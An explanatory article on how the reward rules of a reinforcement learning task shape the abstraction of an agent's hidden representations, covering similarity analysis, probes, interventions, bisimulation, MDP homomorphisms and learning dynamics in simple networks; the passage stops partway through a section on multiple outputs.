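# How the reward structure of a task determines the abstraction of an agent's learned internal representations

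## What an agent's internal representation is, and what it means for it to be coarse or fine

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is an artificial neural network. To turn an input image into an action, the network computes many intermediate values that no programmer specified. The pattern of these values for a given input is the agent's internal representation of that input. Two inputs that look quite different to a person may produce almost the same pattern or patterns with nothing in common, depending partly on what earned the agent reward during training.

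Abstraction here means treating different inputs as the same. A representation is coarse if it ignores many differences between inputs and fine if it keeps them. An agent rewarded for reaching any ball could manage with a single internal feature for "ball", while one rewarded only for reaching the red ball also needs to represent colour. A trained network may not contain exactly the distinctions its task requires, because what it learns also depends on the learning algorithm, how easily each feature can be learned, and the network's initial weights.

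### States, rewards and values

For example, an agent might occupy one square of a small grid that also contains a red ball, a blue ball, a red box and a blue box. It receives an image of the grid and moves up, down, left or right. When it touches any object, the episode ends, the grid resets and a new attempt begins.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of the agent and the four objects. An action is one of the four moves. For each state and action, a transition function gives the next state and a reward function gives the number the agent receives. Together with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, these make up a Markov decision process. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) write it as the tuple ⟨S, A, T, γ, R⟩ in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*. "Markov" means that the next state and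 the reward depend only on the current state and action.

The agent's aim is to collect as much discounted reward as it can:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next move, r₁ the reward for the move after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, an object that gives a reward of 1 and takes three moves to reach is worth 0.9² = 0.81 now, while the same object one move away is worth 1. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often a set of probabilities. A value function gives the discounted future reward the agent can expect from a state, V(s), or from taking an action in a state, Q(s,a). An agent with accurate Q-values needs no separate policy, since it can take the action with the highest value.

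The simplest agents store these values in a table with one entry per state. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* that a table gives the agent no way to apply what it has learned about one state to a similar one. A table is as fine as a representation can be, so if the red ball moves one square to the left, the agent has to learn again from scratch. Researchers brought neural networks into reinforcement learning largely to avoid this problem.

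### Hidden layers and how reward changes them

A deep network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the output of a hidden unit is called its activation. A hidden layer with 512 units turns each input image into a list of 512 activations, which is the image's representation at that layer.

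Suppose the layer has only two units and the agent stands next to the red ball. The activations are (1, 0.5), and the output for "move onto the ball" weights them by 0.1 and 0.2, so the network predicts a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The agent makes the move, receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends, so the prediction was 0.8 too low. Each output weight then changes in proportion to the error and to the activation it multiplies. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights rise to 0.18 and 0.24, which by itself raises the prediction to 0.30. The backpropagation algorithm also uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. The second unit's original output weight was twice the first's, so it receives twice the correction, and its incoming weights change accordingly. The same calculation continues down to the first layer.

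When the episode does not end, there is no final reward to compare the network's estimate with, so training uses the reward just received plus γ times the network's own estimate of the best value available from the next state. This is the training rule of the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from screen images in 2013 and remains the standard example of value-based learning. The main alternative is policy-gradient learning, in which the network outputs action probabilities and training raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected. Its most common form, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually trains a value estimate too, but Halvagal and colleagues describe that estimate as an auxiliary used to make the policy updates less noisy.

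Both methods adjust a hidden unit's weights to improve a prediction of reward or a choice of action. No one specifies what the unit should detect, so what it ends up responding to is a by-product of these adjustments.

### Where the question came from

Researchers began studying these by-products soon after DQN appeared. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) trained DQN agents on three Atari games, Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, and recorded the activations of the last hidden layer, which has 512 units, for 120,000 game states. They then applied t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two or three dimensions while keeping close neighbours close. The 2015 DQN paper had already included such maps, but Zahavy and colleagues also coloured the points by value estimate and by hand-made game features, and examined the clusters one at a time.

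In Pacman, the clusters corresponded to the number of bricks left to eat and the estimated value. In Breakout, where a good player digs a tunnel through the wall of bricks and sends the ball above it, they corresponded to the ball's position and the tunnel's progress. A bug in the emulator sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and these states formed their own cluster, with the same high value estimates as states with a complete tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the representation depended on the game's dynamics as well as its pixels.

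In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers, who earn points only after the submarine has collected six and surfaced. The map separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had a diver on board. Yet having a diver did not raise the value estimates, the agent never collected more than two, and it sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. The hidden layer can evidently represent a distinction whose main use the agent has not learned. The distinction still had some use here, because surfacing with no diver on board costs a life.

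Maps of this kind suggest a grouping but don't show what caused it. Two Pacman screens with few bricks left look alike, so they might appear close together on the map even if the network had learned nothing from reward.

Botvinick and colleagues generalized the observation in 2020. They wrote that a network trained on labelled examples gives similar representations to images with similar labels, whereas a deep reinforcement learning agent tends to associate images with "similar functional task implications". They illustrated this with two t-SNE maps, one of photographs coloured by object class and one of Atari screens coloured by predicted reward. They also warned that features learned from one task's rewards may be useful only for that task and quite wrong for a new one.

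### Shared, separate and magnitude codes

To say anything more exact than "these points lie close together", one has to define what it is for two objects to have the same internal feature. Suppose a researcher records the hidden layer whenever the agent stands directly in front of an object, and averages over many positions in the grid so that location drops out. Each object then has one activation vector. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

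cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

In a shared code, the objects activate the same features in the same direction, while in a separate code each object has its own direction. A magnitude code is a shared code in which the objects differ only in how strongly they activate those features. For example, if the red ball is at (2, 0) and the blue ball is at (1, 0), their dot product is 2 and their lengths are 2 and 1, so the cosine is 2/2 = 1. In a separate code with the balls at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dot product is 0, so the cosine is 0.

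| Code | Red ball | Blue ball | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, equal strength | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Magnitude | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Partly shared | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 1.41 |
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Almost no activation | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 0 | 0.014 |

The layer has lost the difference between the two balls only in the first row. No later layer can recover it there, because both balls now produce the same input. In a magnitude code the balls share a feature, but a later unit that switches on when the first activation exceeds 1.5 will switch on for the red ball and not the blue one. An agent can therefore have one feature for both balls and still tell them apart. The direction matters and the individual unit seldom does, because in a layer of 512 units an object's direction will normally be a mixture of many.

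The cosine in the last row is misleading because it is 0, as for the separate code, even though both vectors are tiny and nearly coincide. Dividing by the lengths hides the fact that the layer hardly responds to either ball. Small disturbances can also greatly change the direction of a short vector. Adding 0.01 to the second entry of (1, 0) gives a vector whose cosine with the original is 0.99995, but the same addition to (0.01, 0) gives a cosine of 0.71. The cosine is undefined if either vector is zero. Cosines for objects that the agent may have learned to ignore should therefore be reported with the vectors' lengths.

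### Measuring a representation

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, extends this comparison to a whole set of inputs. The researcher computes the similarity of every pair among n inputs, puts the results in an n × n table, and checks whether the pairs that a hypothesis predicts will be similar are more similar than pairs in general. Because the table contains only relations between inputs, researchers can use it to compare networks of different sizes, or a network with a brain.

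Halvagal and colleagues subtract the average activation over all states before taking cosines. This is sensible because activations that are never negative can never have a negative cosine, but it changes what a magnitude code looks like. If the red ball is (2, 0), the blue ball (0.5, 0) and both boxes (0, 0), the raw cosine between the balls is 1. The average of the four vectors is (0.625, 0), and subtracting it changes the first entry to 1.375 for the red ball, −0.125 for the blue ball and −0.625 for each box. The balls now have a cosine of −1, and the blue ball has a cosine of 1 with the boxes. If the blue ball were at (1, 0) instead, its cosine with the red ball would still be 1 after the subtraction. So when an object's activation is near the average, a modest difference in its strength can change the sign of its cosine with other objects.

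A deeper problem is that similarity follows whatever varies most in the layer, which need not be what the network uses most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, an easy one that was linear in the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network reported both without error on new data, yet in the last layer before the output the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. In a similarity analysis, networks trained on both properties looked much like networks trained on the easy one alone, and cosine similarity showed the same bias. The order of learning explains part of the gap in variance, which narrowed when the network learned the hard property first. In a grid where colour is easy to detect and shape is hard, an agent might depend on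 both while the similarity table shows little except colour.

The second method is the linear probe. A researcher keeps the agent's weights fixed, trains a separate classifier of the form ŷ = g(Wh + b) on the hidden activations h to predict some property such as colour, and checks its accuracy on held-out activations. Linear probes are popular because they can compute little themselves. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common concern that a more complex probe may infer features that the network itself does not use.

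Even a simple probe can fit arbitrary labels when there are few objects. In three or more dimensions, a flat boundary can split four points in every possible way if they do not all lie in one plane, so a probe given one vector for each of four objects would "find" colour, shape or any other two-way grouping. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, recommend a control task in which the same probe is trained on random labels and that accuracy is subtracted from its accuracy on the real property. Like cosine similarity, probe accuracy is also insensitive to the size of the vectors, since a classifier with large enough weights can separate (0.01, 0) from (0, 0.01).

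A successful probe cannot show that the agent uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on language networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, both main verbs in every pair were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. A probe still recovered tense from these networks with 78 to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did about equally well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%. The probe had a hidden layer, so a linear one might have recovered less. The same problem can arise with game-playing agents. Colour is present in the pixels, and a network with random weights will pass some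 of it on, so a probe may detect colour in an agent whose reward has never depended on it. To check for this, one can compare the probe's accuracy on the network before and after training.

Interventions address the question of use directly, because the researcher changes the activations and watches what the agent does. One kind removes a property. If w is the direction that a probe has found for colour, then

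h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

is the activation vector with its component along w taken out; for h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 0) the result is (0, 1). Another kind, activation patching, copies a component from one input into another, for instance from the red ball into the blue ball, to see whether the agent now approaches the blue ball as it would the red. A third, steering, adds a multiple of a chosen direction. If behaviour changes in the predicted way, the direction has a causal influence on it.

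A null result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that unchanged behaviour after a removal does not prove the property was unused, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another route. The removal may also be incomplete or damage something else.

A positive result from an intervention can also mislead, because the edited activation vector may be one that the network would never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If all natural vectors lie within a circle of radius 1, for example, combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which has length 1.41 and falls outside the circle. They found that three widely used kinds of intervention all moved activations in real networks away from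 their natural distribution. This is often harmless because the change does not affect later layers. But the edit can also activate pathways that are idle in normal operation, and the network then behaves as the hypothesis predicted for a reason unrelated to how it usually works. Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers mostly intervene on features they have already found by other means, so a feature that similarity analysis missed will tend to go untested.

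It therefore seems wise to ask for more than one kind of evidence before saying that an agent distinguishes red from blue. Lampinen and colleagues' working criterion is that activity counts as representing something if the content can be reliably decoded from it and if intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. This is stricter than the plain sense of "representation" as a pattern of activations, and closer to what people usually want to know about an agent.

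### Four reward rules for the same four objects

The grid with two balls and two boxes makes it possible to vary the reward and nothing else. The images, the moves and the end of the episode on contact stay the same, and only the payments differ:

| Rule | Red ball | Blue ball | Red box | Blue box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D, odd phases | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
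| D, even phases | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An object that gives 0 reward still matters, because touching it ends the episode. Under rule A, an agent that bumps into a box loses its chance at the red ball until the grid resets. Each rule implies a partition of the objects into groups whose members the agent could treat as equivalent without losing reward. If hidden layers differ more between agents trained under different rules than between agents trained under the same rule from different random starting weights, the reward is the natural explanation.

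In Rule D, a phase is a period, possibly many episodes long, during which the same object gives reward. The rule doesn't specify whether the agent has a phase signal, which could be a visible cue, such as a coloured border around the grid, or a memory of which ball last gave reward.

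## Which differences between objects a reward function makes relevant

For rules A, B and C, one can work out before training any network which objects an agent may treat alike. The answer depends on the rewards, how the grid behaves, and what merging two states must preserve. The last matters because an agent that only needs to pick the best move can ignore more differences than one that has to predict its future rewards.

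### Bisimulation

The strictest requirement in common use is bisimulation. Two states s and t are bisimilar if they meet two conditions for every action a:

R(s, a) = R(t, a)

Σ T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | t, a), summing over the states s′ in C, for every group C of bisimilar states

Two states belong in the same group only if each action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads into each group with the same probability, though the exact next states may differ. This definition is circular because the second condition refers to the groups being defined. In practice, one starts with a coarse grouping and splits it until both conditions hold.

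Bisimulation relates whole states, but we can extend it to objects in the four-object grid by treating two objects as equivalent if swapping their positions always produces a bisimilar state. Under rule B, contact with either ball gives a reward of 1, so swapping the balls doesn't change the reward for any move. Each move also either ends the episode in both the original and swapped states or leads to two new states that again differ only by the swap. Both conditions for bisimulation therefore hold, and the balls are equivalent. The red ball and the red box are not equivalent, because if they are swapped when the agent is next to the ball, the move that would have given a reward of 1 gives 0.

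The same reasoning gives the partitions for the other rules:

| Rule | Partition of the objects | States left on a 5 × 5 grid |
|---|---|---|
| A | {red ball}, {blue ball, red box, blue box} | 1,062,600 |
| B | {red ball, blue ball}, {red box, blue box} | 1,593,900 |
| C | {red ball, blue ball, red box, blue box} | 265,650 |

Without merging, a 5 × 5 grid has 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 = 6,375,600 states, since the agent and the four objects each occupy a different square. Under rule A, the three worthless objects can be arranged in six ways on the same squares, so merging these arrangements divides the number of states by 6. The divisor is 4 under rule B and 24 under rule C. Bisimulation also merges other states, such as all those in which worthless objects trap the agent in a corner and no reward is possible.

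Rules A and B both divide the objects into two groups. The agent needs both shape and colour to tell the groups apart under rule A, but only shape under rule B. It needs neither under rule C. Under every rule, the agent must distinguish objects from empty floor, because contact with an object ends the episode. Rule D has no single grouping, because its reward function changes from phase to phase.

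### MDP homomorphisms

Bisimulation compares the same action in both states, so it does not group states that match only after their actions are relabeled. Halvagal and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of four squares, in which the only reward is for reaching the top right corner. The agent can reach it by moving up from the bottom right corner or right from the top left. These two positions are mirror images, but moving up earns the reward from one and runs into a wall from the other, so they are not bisimilar. No other squares in this grid are bisimilar either, so bisimulation cannot reduce the number of states.

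An MDP homomorphism can. Let σ reflect the grid along the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, and let α relabel the actions to match, exchanging up with right and down with left. The reflection is a symmetry of the task if, for all states and actions,

R(σ(s), α(a)) = R(s, a)

T(σ(s′) | σ(s), α(a)) = T(s′ | s, a)

Both equations hold here. Moving up from the bottom right leads to the goal, and so does the relabelled action, moving right, from the reflected state, the top left. The two corners therefore merge, leaving a smaller task with three states: the start, a middle state and the goal. In the middle state, the agent can move to the goal or away from it. Moving to the goal means going up if the agent is in the bottom right corner and right if it is in the top left. A table for the original task needs 16 action values, one for each action in each state. The reflection pairs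 them up, so eight are enough. A solution of the smaller task also gives a solution of the original one.

*Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ravindran and Barto, 2001) developed this extension because existing methods of shrinking decision problems did not exploit such symmetries. These symmetries also occur outside toy grids. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is on the ground, and the left leg when the right is. An abstraction that merges states but not actions cannot represent the two halves of a stride as the same situation.

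In the four-object grid, homomorphisms also merge each state with its mirror image by swapping left and right. A square has eight symmetries, including the one that changes nothing, and under rule C they reduce the 265,650 states to about 33,500. The objects are still grouped as before, because the agent touches every object in the same way. The grouping would change if the agent had to push balls and pull boxes to earn a reward of 1, and the wrong action earned no reward. Bisimulation would then keep balls and boxes separate, while a homomorphism would merge them by matching "push" at a ball with "pull" at a box.

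### From the whole model to the best action

An agent may not need to preserve this much. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges five kinds of state abstraction in a hierarchy from fine to coarse. None of the five changes the actions' labels.

| What the abstraction preserves | Condition for putting two states in one group |
|---|---|
| Model | They are bisimilar |
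| All action values | Every action has the same value in both, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards |
| Optimal action values | Every action has the same value in both if the agent acts optimally afterwards |
| Optimal action and its value | The best action is the same and has the same value |
| Optimal action | The best action is the same |

An abstraction that meets the condition in one row also meets the conditions in all the rows below it, but meeting the condition in one row never guarantees meeting the condition in the row above. For example, suppose every action in one state leads to a square where any move gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. In another state, every action leads with equal probability to a square where any move gives a reward of 1 or to one where any move gives 0. The expected reward from both states is 0.5 under every policy, so they have the same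 action values. But they are not bisimilar, because the squares they lead to are not equivalent.

Two states can also have the same value under the optimal policy and different values under a worse one. For example, one state might lead to a square where any of four moves gives a reward of 1, and another to a square where only one of the four does. An optimal agent gets the same reward from both, but an agent that moves at random gets four times as much from the first on average.

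Under rule A, when the agent is directly to the left of the red ball, moving right is the best action and has a value of 1, whatever is behind the agent. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping back has a value of 0.9² = 0.81 if the floor behind the agent is empty, because the agent can still reach the ball on its third move, but a value of 0 if a blue box is there. An abstraction that preserves every optimal action value must therefore distinguish the box from empty floor, while one that preserves only the best action and its value can ignore the box here, but not when it is between the agent and the ball.

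In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman built a small grid world that separates three of the levels. The agent has a horizontal and vertical position and two numbers, "color" and "counter", either of which it can raise by one at any location. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, while the penalty for raising the color grows with the color's current value. The agent must track both position and color to preserve every optimal action value, because color affects the penalty for an action, even though that action is never worth taking. Position is enough to preserve the best action and its value, and the horizontal coordinate is enough to preserve the best action alone. But planning with only that coordinate produced a suboptimal policy in the full task.

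### When the best action is the same but the value differs

Levels of abstraction also differ in which objects they distinguish. Suppose each episode puts a single ball in the grid, either red or blue, and touching it gives a reward of 1 if it is red and 0.5 if it is blue. The best route to the ball does not depend on its colour, but its value does, since a red ball three moves away has a value of 0.81 and a blue one 0.405. An agent therefore needs to represent colour to predict its reward but not to choose its moves, so an abstraction that preserves only the optimal action can merge the two colours. All the others in the table must keep them apart.

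This result depends on the balls never appearing together. If both were in the grid, the agent would have to weigh distance against reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, it should make up to six extra moves to reach the red ball, because 0.9⁶ (about 0.53) is above one half and 0.9⁷ (about 0.48) is below it. Swapping the balls would then change the best move in some states, so even the coarsest level in the table would distinguish them. Which differences are relevant therefore depends on the choices the task presents as well as on the rewards.

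Merging states because they share a best action can also make an algorithm that learns values choose the wrong action. Suppose the agent starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a room with the red ball one move away. The right door leads to a room with the blue ball in the same place, and going through it gives a bonus of 0.1. The left door is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the right one 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the agent should go left. The best action in both rooms is to move onto the ball, so an abstraction that preserves only best actions can treat them as a single room, with a single value v between 0.5 and 1. The left door then appears to be worth 0.9v and the right one 0.1 + 0.9v, so the agent goes right, and more experience with the balls does not correct the error.

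The merged states can still express the optimal policy, because "go left in the hall, then move onto the ball" doesn't depend on which room the agent is in. This helps explain an apparent contradiction in Abel (2020), *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. Abel's table of abstractions gives a value loss of zero for merging states with the same best action, but a theorem a page later shows that this kind of abstraction does not always preserve the optimal policy. He defines value loss as the gap between the optimal policy and the best policy that the merged states can express, and in the hall that gap is zero. The optimal policy can be lost when an agent computes values for the merged states and then acts on those values.

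Walsh and colleagues give the corresponding results for Q-learning, the table-based algorithm that DQN extends. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the abstraction preserves the model, all action values or the optimal action values. If the abstraction preserves only the best action and its value, Q-learning may not converge unless the agent gathers its experience with a fixed policy, though the actions it ranks highest are still optimal. If the abstraction preserves only the best action, Q-learning can settle on a suboptimal policy, but Walsh and colleagues add that methods that search for a policy directly may still work. An agent that learns values therefore has a reason to keep distinctions that an agent learning only a policy could do without.

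### Differences too small to matter

All these definitions require exact equality. Even if the blue ball gave a reward of 0.98 instead of 0.5, every level that preserves values would still separate it from the red one. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies approximate abstractions because exact ones don't help when no two situations are fully alike.

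One approximate version merges two states if none of their optimal action values differ by more than ε. Abel lists a bound of 2εR/(1 − γ)² on the resulting loss, where R is the largest reward. This bound can be very loose. With both balls in the grid, and rewards of 1 and 0.98, an agent that ignored colour and went to the nearer ball would lose at most 0.02, which happens when the balls are equally close and it picks the blue one. For ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 4, more than the agent can receive in an episode.

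Approximate equality also doesn't produce a unique partition. If three balls give rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0.98 and ε is 0.01, the second can be grouped with either of the others, but the first and third can't be grouped together. Dividing the values into intervals of fixed width avoids this problem, but the boundaries are arbitrary. With a width of 0.5, a value of 0.51 falls in the same interval as 1 and a different interval from 0.50.

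Another approach is to drop the groups and measure how far two states are from being equivalent. Rosas reviews such bisimulation metrics. For deterministic moves, the distance between two states is

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ d(s′, t′) ]

where s′ and t′ are the states that action a leads to. The distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. In the game with one ball at a time, paying 1 or 0.5, a red ball and a blue ball one move away are at a distance of 0.5. Three moves away, the distance is 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, so the colour matters less the further the agent is from the ball. A related metric compares each action with its best match in the other state, which makes the two corners of the small grid identical again.

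Rosas uses distances of this kind to decide how fine an abstraction should be at each stage of learning. He bounds the error in an agent's values by 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of a learning error, which measures how poorly the agent has solved the simplified task so far, and an abstraction error, which measures what the simplification leaves out. Early on, the learning error dominates, so adding detail helps little. His rule is to refine the abstraction once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

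### Finding the groups from experience

So far, the groups have come from someone who knows the rules of the task. Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022), in *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, find them from a fixed set of recorded moves and rewards. They look for a reward-predictive abstraction, a function φ that replaces each state by a group while keeping enough information to predict future rewards:

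f(φ(s), a₁, …, aₙ) = E[(r₁, …, rₙ) | s, a₁, …, aₙ]

The right side is the sequence of rewards expected after starting in state s and taking any actions a₁ to aₙ. The function f on the left must produce the same sequence from only the group and the actions. In a deterministic task, the coarsest abstraction of this kind gives the same groups as bisimulation.

Their example is Column World, a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it enters a cell in the rightmost column. The row does not affect future rewards, so four groups, one per column, can replace the 16 cells. The algorithm finds these groups by starting with all the cells in one group and splitting it.

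It first separates cells by their immediate reward. In the illustration, the reward belongs to the cells in the rightmost column, so this step splits them from the other twelve. Two groups are too few, because the group of twelve includes both the third column, where a move to the right earns a reward, and the first two columns, where it does not.

The next step therefore compares where each action leads, using successor features, which count the agent's visits to each group and discount later visits. In this example, the counts are written as (unrewarded, rewarded) and the discount factor γ is 0.4. An agent that moves right from the third column visits the unrewarded group and then the rewarded group, so its count begins (1, 0.4). From the second column, both visits are to the unrewarded group, so the count begins (1.4, 0). The algorithm estimates later visits from the group the agent has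 just entered, not the individual cell. The first two columns therefore have the same counts, and only the third splits off into its own group.

With three groups, the first two columns no longer match, because moving right leads into the third column's group from the second column but not from the first, so they split and there are now four groups. Moving up or down never changes the column, and moving sideways has the same effect in every row, so the next pass splits nothing and the algorithm stops. If the task assigned the reward to the move instead of the cell, the third column would already be separate after the first step, and the algorithm would reach the same result one round earlier.

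The small discount factor ensures that later visits cannot cancel out a difference in the next one. In the example, later visits together add at most 0.4² + 0.4³ + … ≈ 0.27 to a count, which is less than the difference of 0.4. In general, γ²/(1 − γ) is smaller than γ only if γ is below one half, and the convergence proof assumes such a value. Lehnert and colleagues found that much higher discount factors worked in their simulations. The proof relies on the algorithm never rejoining groups that it has split and never separating two states that lead to the same expected rewards, so the algorithm ends with as few groups as possible. The proof also assumes that the neural networks that predict rewards and next groups make sufficiently small errors.

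The next test of the method used images. In a combination lock task, the agent sees three handwritten digits and chooses which dial to turn. It earns a reward when the left and centre dials both show nine. The right dial is broken and has no effect. After setting aside less than 0.5% of the data in spurious groups, the algorithm reduced the thousand possible combinations to exactly the hundred settings of the two working dials, ignoring the broken one.

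That representation is fine for a task with a single reward. Every setting of the working dials matters because the agent needs to know how many turns remain before the reward. A policy needs much less information, since it is enough to turn the left dial until it shows nine and then turn the centre dial. Similarly, the best move in each of the first three columns of Column World is to the right, but the agent must tell those columns apart to predict when the reward will come.

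On the four-object grid with rule A, the same procedure would first pick out the states in which the agent is next to the red ball, because a move can earn a reward only from those states. It would not yet distinguish stepping onto the blue box from stepping onto empty floor, because both give a reward of 0. It would separate them when it compared where the moves lead, since no rewards follow the box, while the agent may still reach the ball from the floor. It would never separate the blue box from the blue ball.

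### Why a trained network may keep more

These results identify the distinctions that an agent can drop without losing reward or the ability to predict it, but they do not show that a trained network will drop them. Each condition in the hierarchy limits which states may be grouped together, but none requires any states to be grouped, so a table with a separate entry for every state satisfies them all.

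A partition also does not determine the directions of the activation vectors. In the game where the balls give rewards of 1 and 0.5, a network that predicts value has to distinguish them, but it could use either a magnitude code or a separate code. Even where the theory allows two objects to be merged, the network can merge them only at the output. Suppose that under rule B the hidden layer represents the red ball as (1, 0) and the blue ball as (0, 1), and both output weights are 1. The network then correctly predicts a value of 1 for each ball. The error is zero, so training leaves the weights unchanged, even though the hidden layer separates two objects that bisimulation treats as equivalent.

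The learning method partly determines which states an agent merges. Halvagal and colleagues trained DQN and PPO on the same maze with networks that were identical up to the output. Both methods solved the task, but they merged different states. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that no formal theory yet predicts which symmetries a given method will produce.

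## How learning from reward merges or separates hidden features

How the weights change during training determines whether two equally valued balls end up with the same hidden vector or different ones. For a network without nonlinear units, we can calculate the weights throughout training.

### One value for each object

Suppose a network has only to predict the value of touching each object. Its input has one entry per object, set to 1 for the object in front of the agent and 0 for the others, so to begin with the four objects have nothing in common. The weights leading from object i's entry to the hidden layer are then the object's hidden vector hᵢ, and the prediction is w · hᵢ, where w is the vector of output weights. If touching object i is worth yᵢ and the learning rate is λ, one step of gradient descent makes these changes:

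Δhᵢ = λ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ) w

Δw = λ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ) hᵢ

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analysed this rule in networks that learn the properties of animals and plants. If the network learns values instead of properties, the same rule describes how reward changes the hidden layer. The reward affects only the size and sign of the error in brackets, so the hidden vector moves along w for every object.

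In an example with two hidden units and a learning rate of 0.1, the initial weights are small: w = (0.02, 0.01), with the red ball at (0.01, −0.01) and the blue ball at (0, 0.01). The balls start with a cosine of −0.71. Under rule B, where both balls give a reward of 1, the first predictions are close to 0 and both errors are close to 1, so each ball moves by about (0.002, 0.001). The output weights also move towards the balls, which makes the next steps larger. Growth is slow at first, then fast, and stops when the predictions are right.

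By then the initial weights hardly matter, and the hidden vector of every object with a value lies along w. The vector's length must be yᵢ/‖w‖ for the prediction to be correct. The two layers of weights also grow by matching amounts, so ‖w‖² ends up equal to the sum of the squared lengths of the hidden vectors. Together these conditions give a length of yᵢ/√‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values.

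| Values of red ball, blue ball, red box, blue box | Lengths of the hidden vectors | Code for the two balls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (rule B) | 0.84, 0.84, ≈0, ≈0 | Shared, equal strength |
| 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.47, ≈0, ≈0 | Magnitude |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (rule A) | 1, ≈0, ≈0, ≈0 | Blue ball barely represented |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (rule C) | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | Shared, equal strength |

When the balls have equal values, subtracting one update from the other gives the change in the difference between them, d = h_red − h_blue:

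Δd = −λ (w · d) w

The part of the difference that lies along w shrinks and the rest stays the same, so with a small learning rate the distance between the balls' vectors never grows. In the example, this distance starts at 0.022, and by the end the vectors are about 0.84 long and at most about 0.022 apart, so their cosine is above 0.999.

If the balls are worth 1 and 0.5, both representations still move along w, but the blue ball's stops halfway. They end up pointing in the same direction, with lengths in a 2:1 ratio. This is a magnitude code, which researchers have also looked for in a game-playing agent. For an object worth 0, the error is −w · hᵢ, so training only removes the component of hᵢ along w. The rest of hᵢ keeps its small initial value, so cosines computed from it mean little.

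The same arithmetic applies to anything else with a value. Stepping onto empty floor one move away from the red ball is worth 0.9, so the floor's representation would point in the same direction as the ball's and be 0.9 times as long. In this network, the box differs from the floor because it lacks a feature that the floor has.

Most networks also have an output bias, a constant added to every prediction, which changes how they represent objects worth 0. The bias learns quickly because its growth doesn't depend on two layers of small weights growing together. Under rule B it first settles at 0.5, the average value, and the hidden layer then has to supply +0.5 for the balls and −0.5 for the boxes. Balls and boxes end up with equally long vectors pointing in opposite directions. Under rule C the bias predicts 1 for everything, and the hidden vectors of all four objects stay near their initial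 values. So, more exactly, an object is barely represented when its value equals what the network would predict without any input, rather than whenever its value is 0.

### Several outputs and the rank rule

With one output there is only one direction to move in. Suppose now that the agent can push or pull, and that the red ball pays 1 only if pushed and the blue ball 1 only if pulled. The network has an output for each action, with targets of (1, 0) for the red ball and (0, 1) for the blue. Each output has its own weight vector, and an object's hidden vector moves by the sum of the errors times these vectors:

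Δhᵢ = λ [(error for push) w_push + (error for pull) w_pull]

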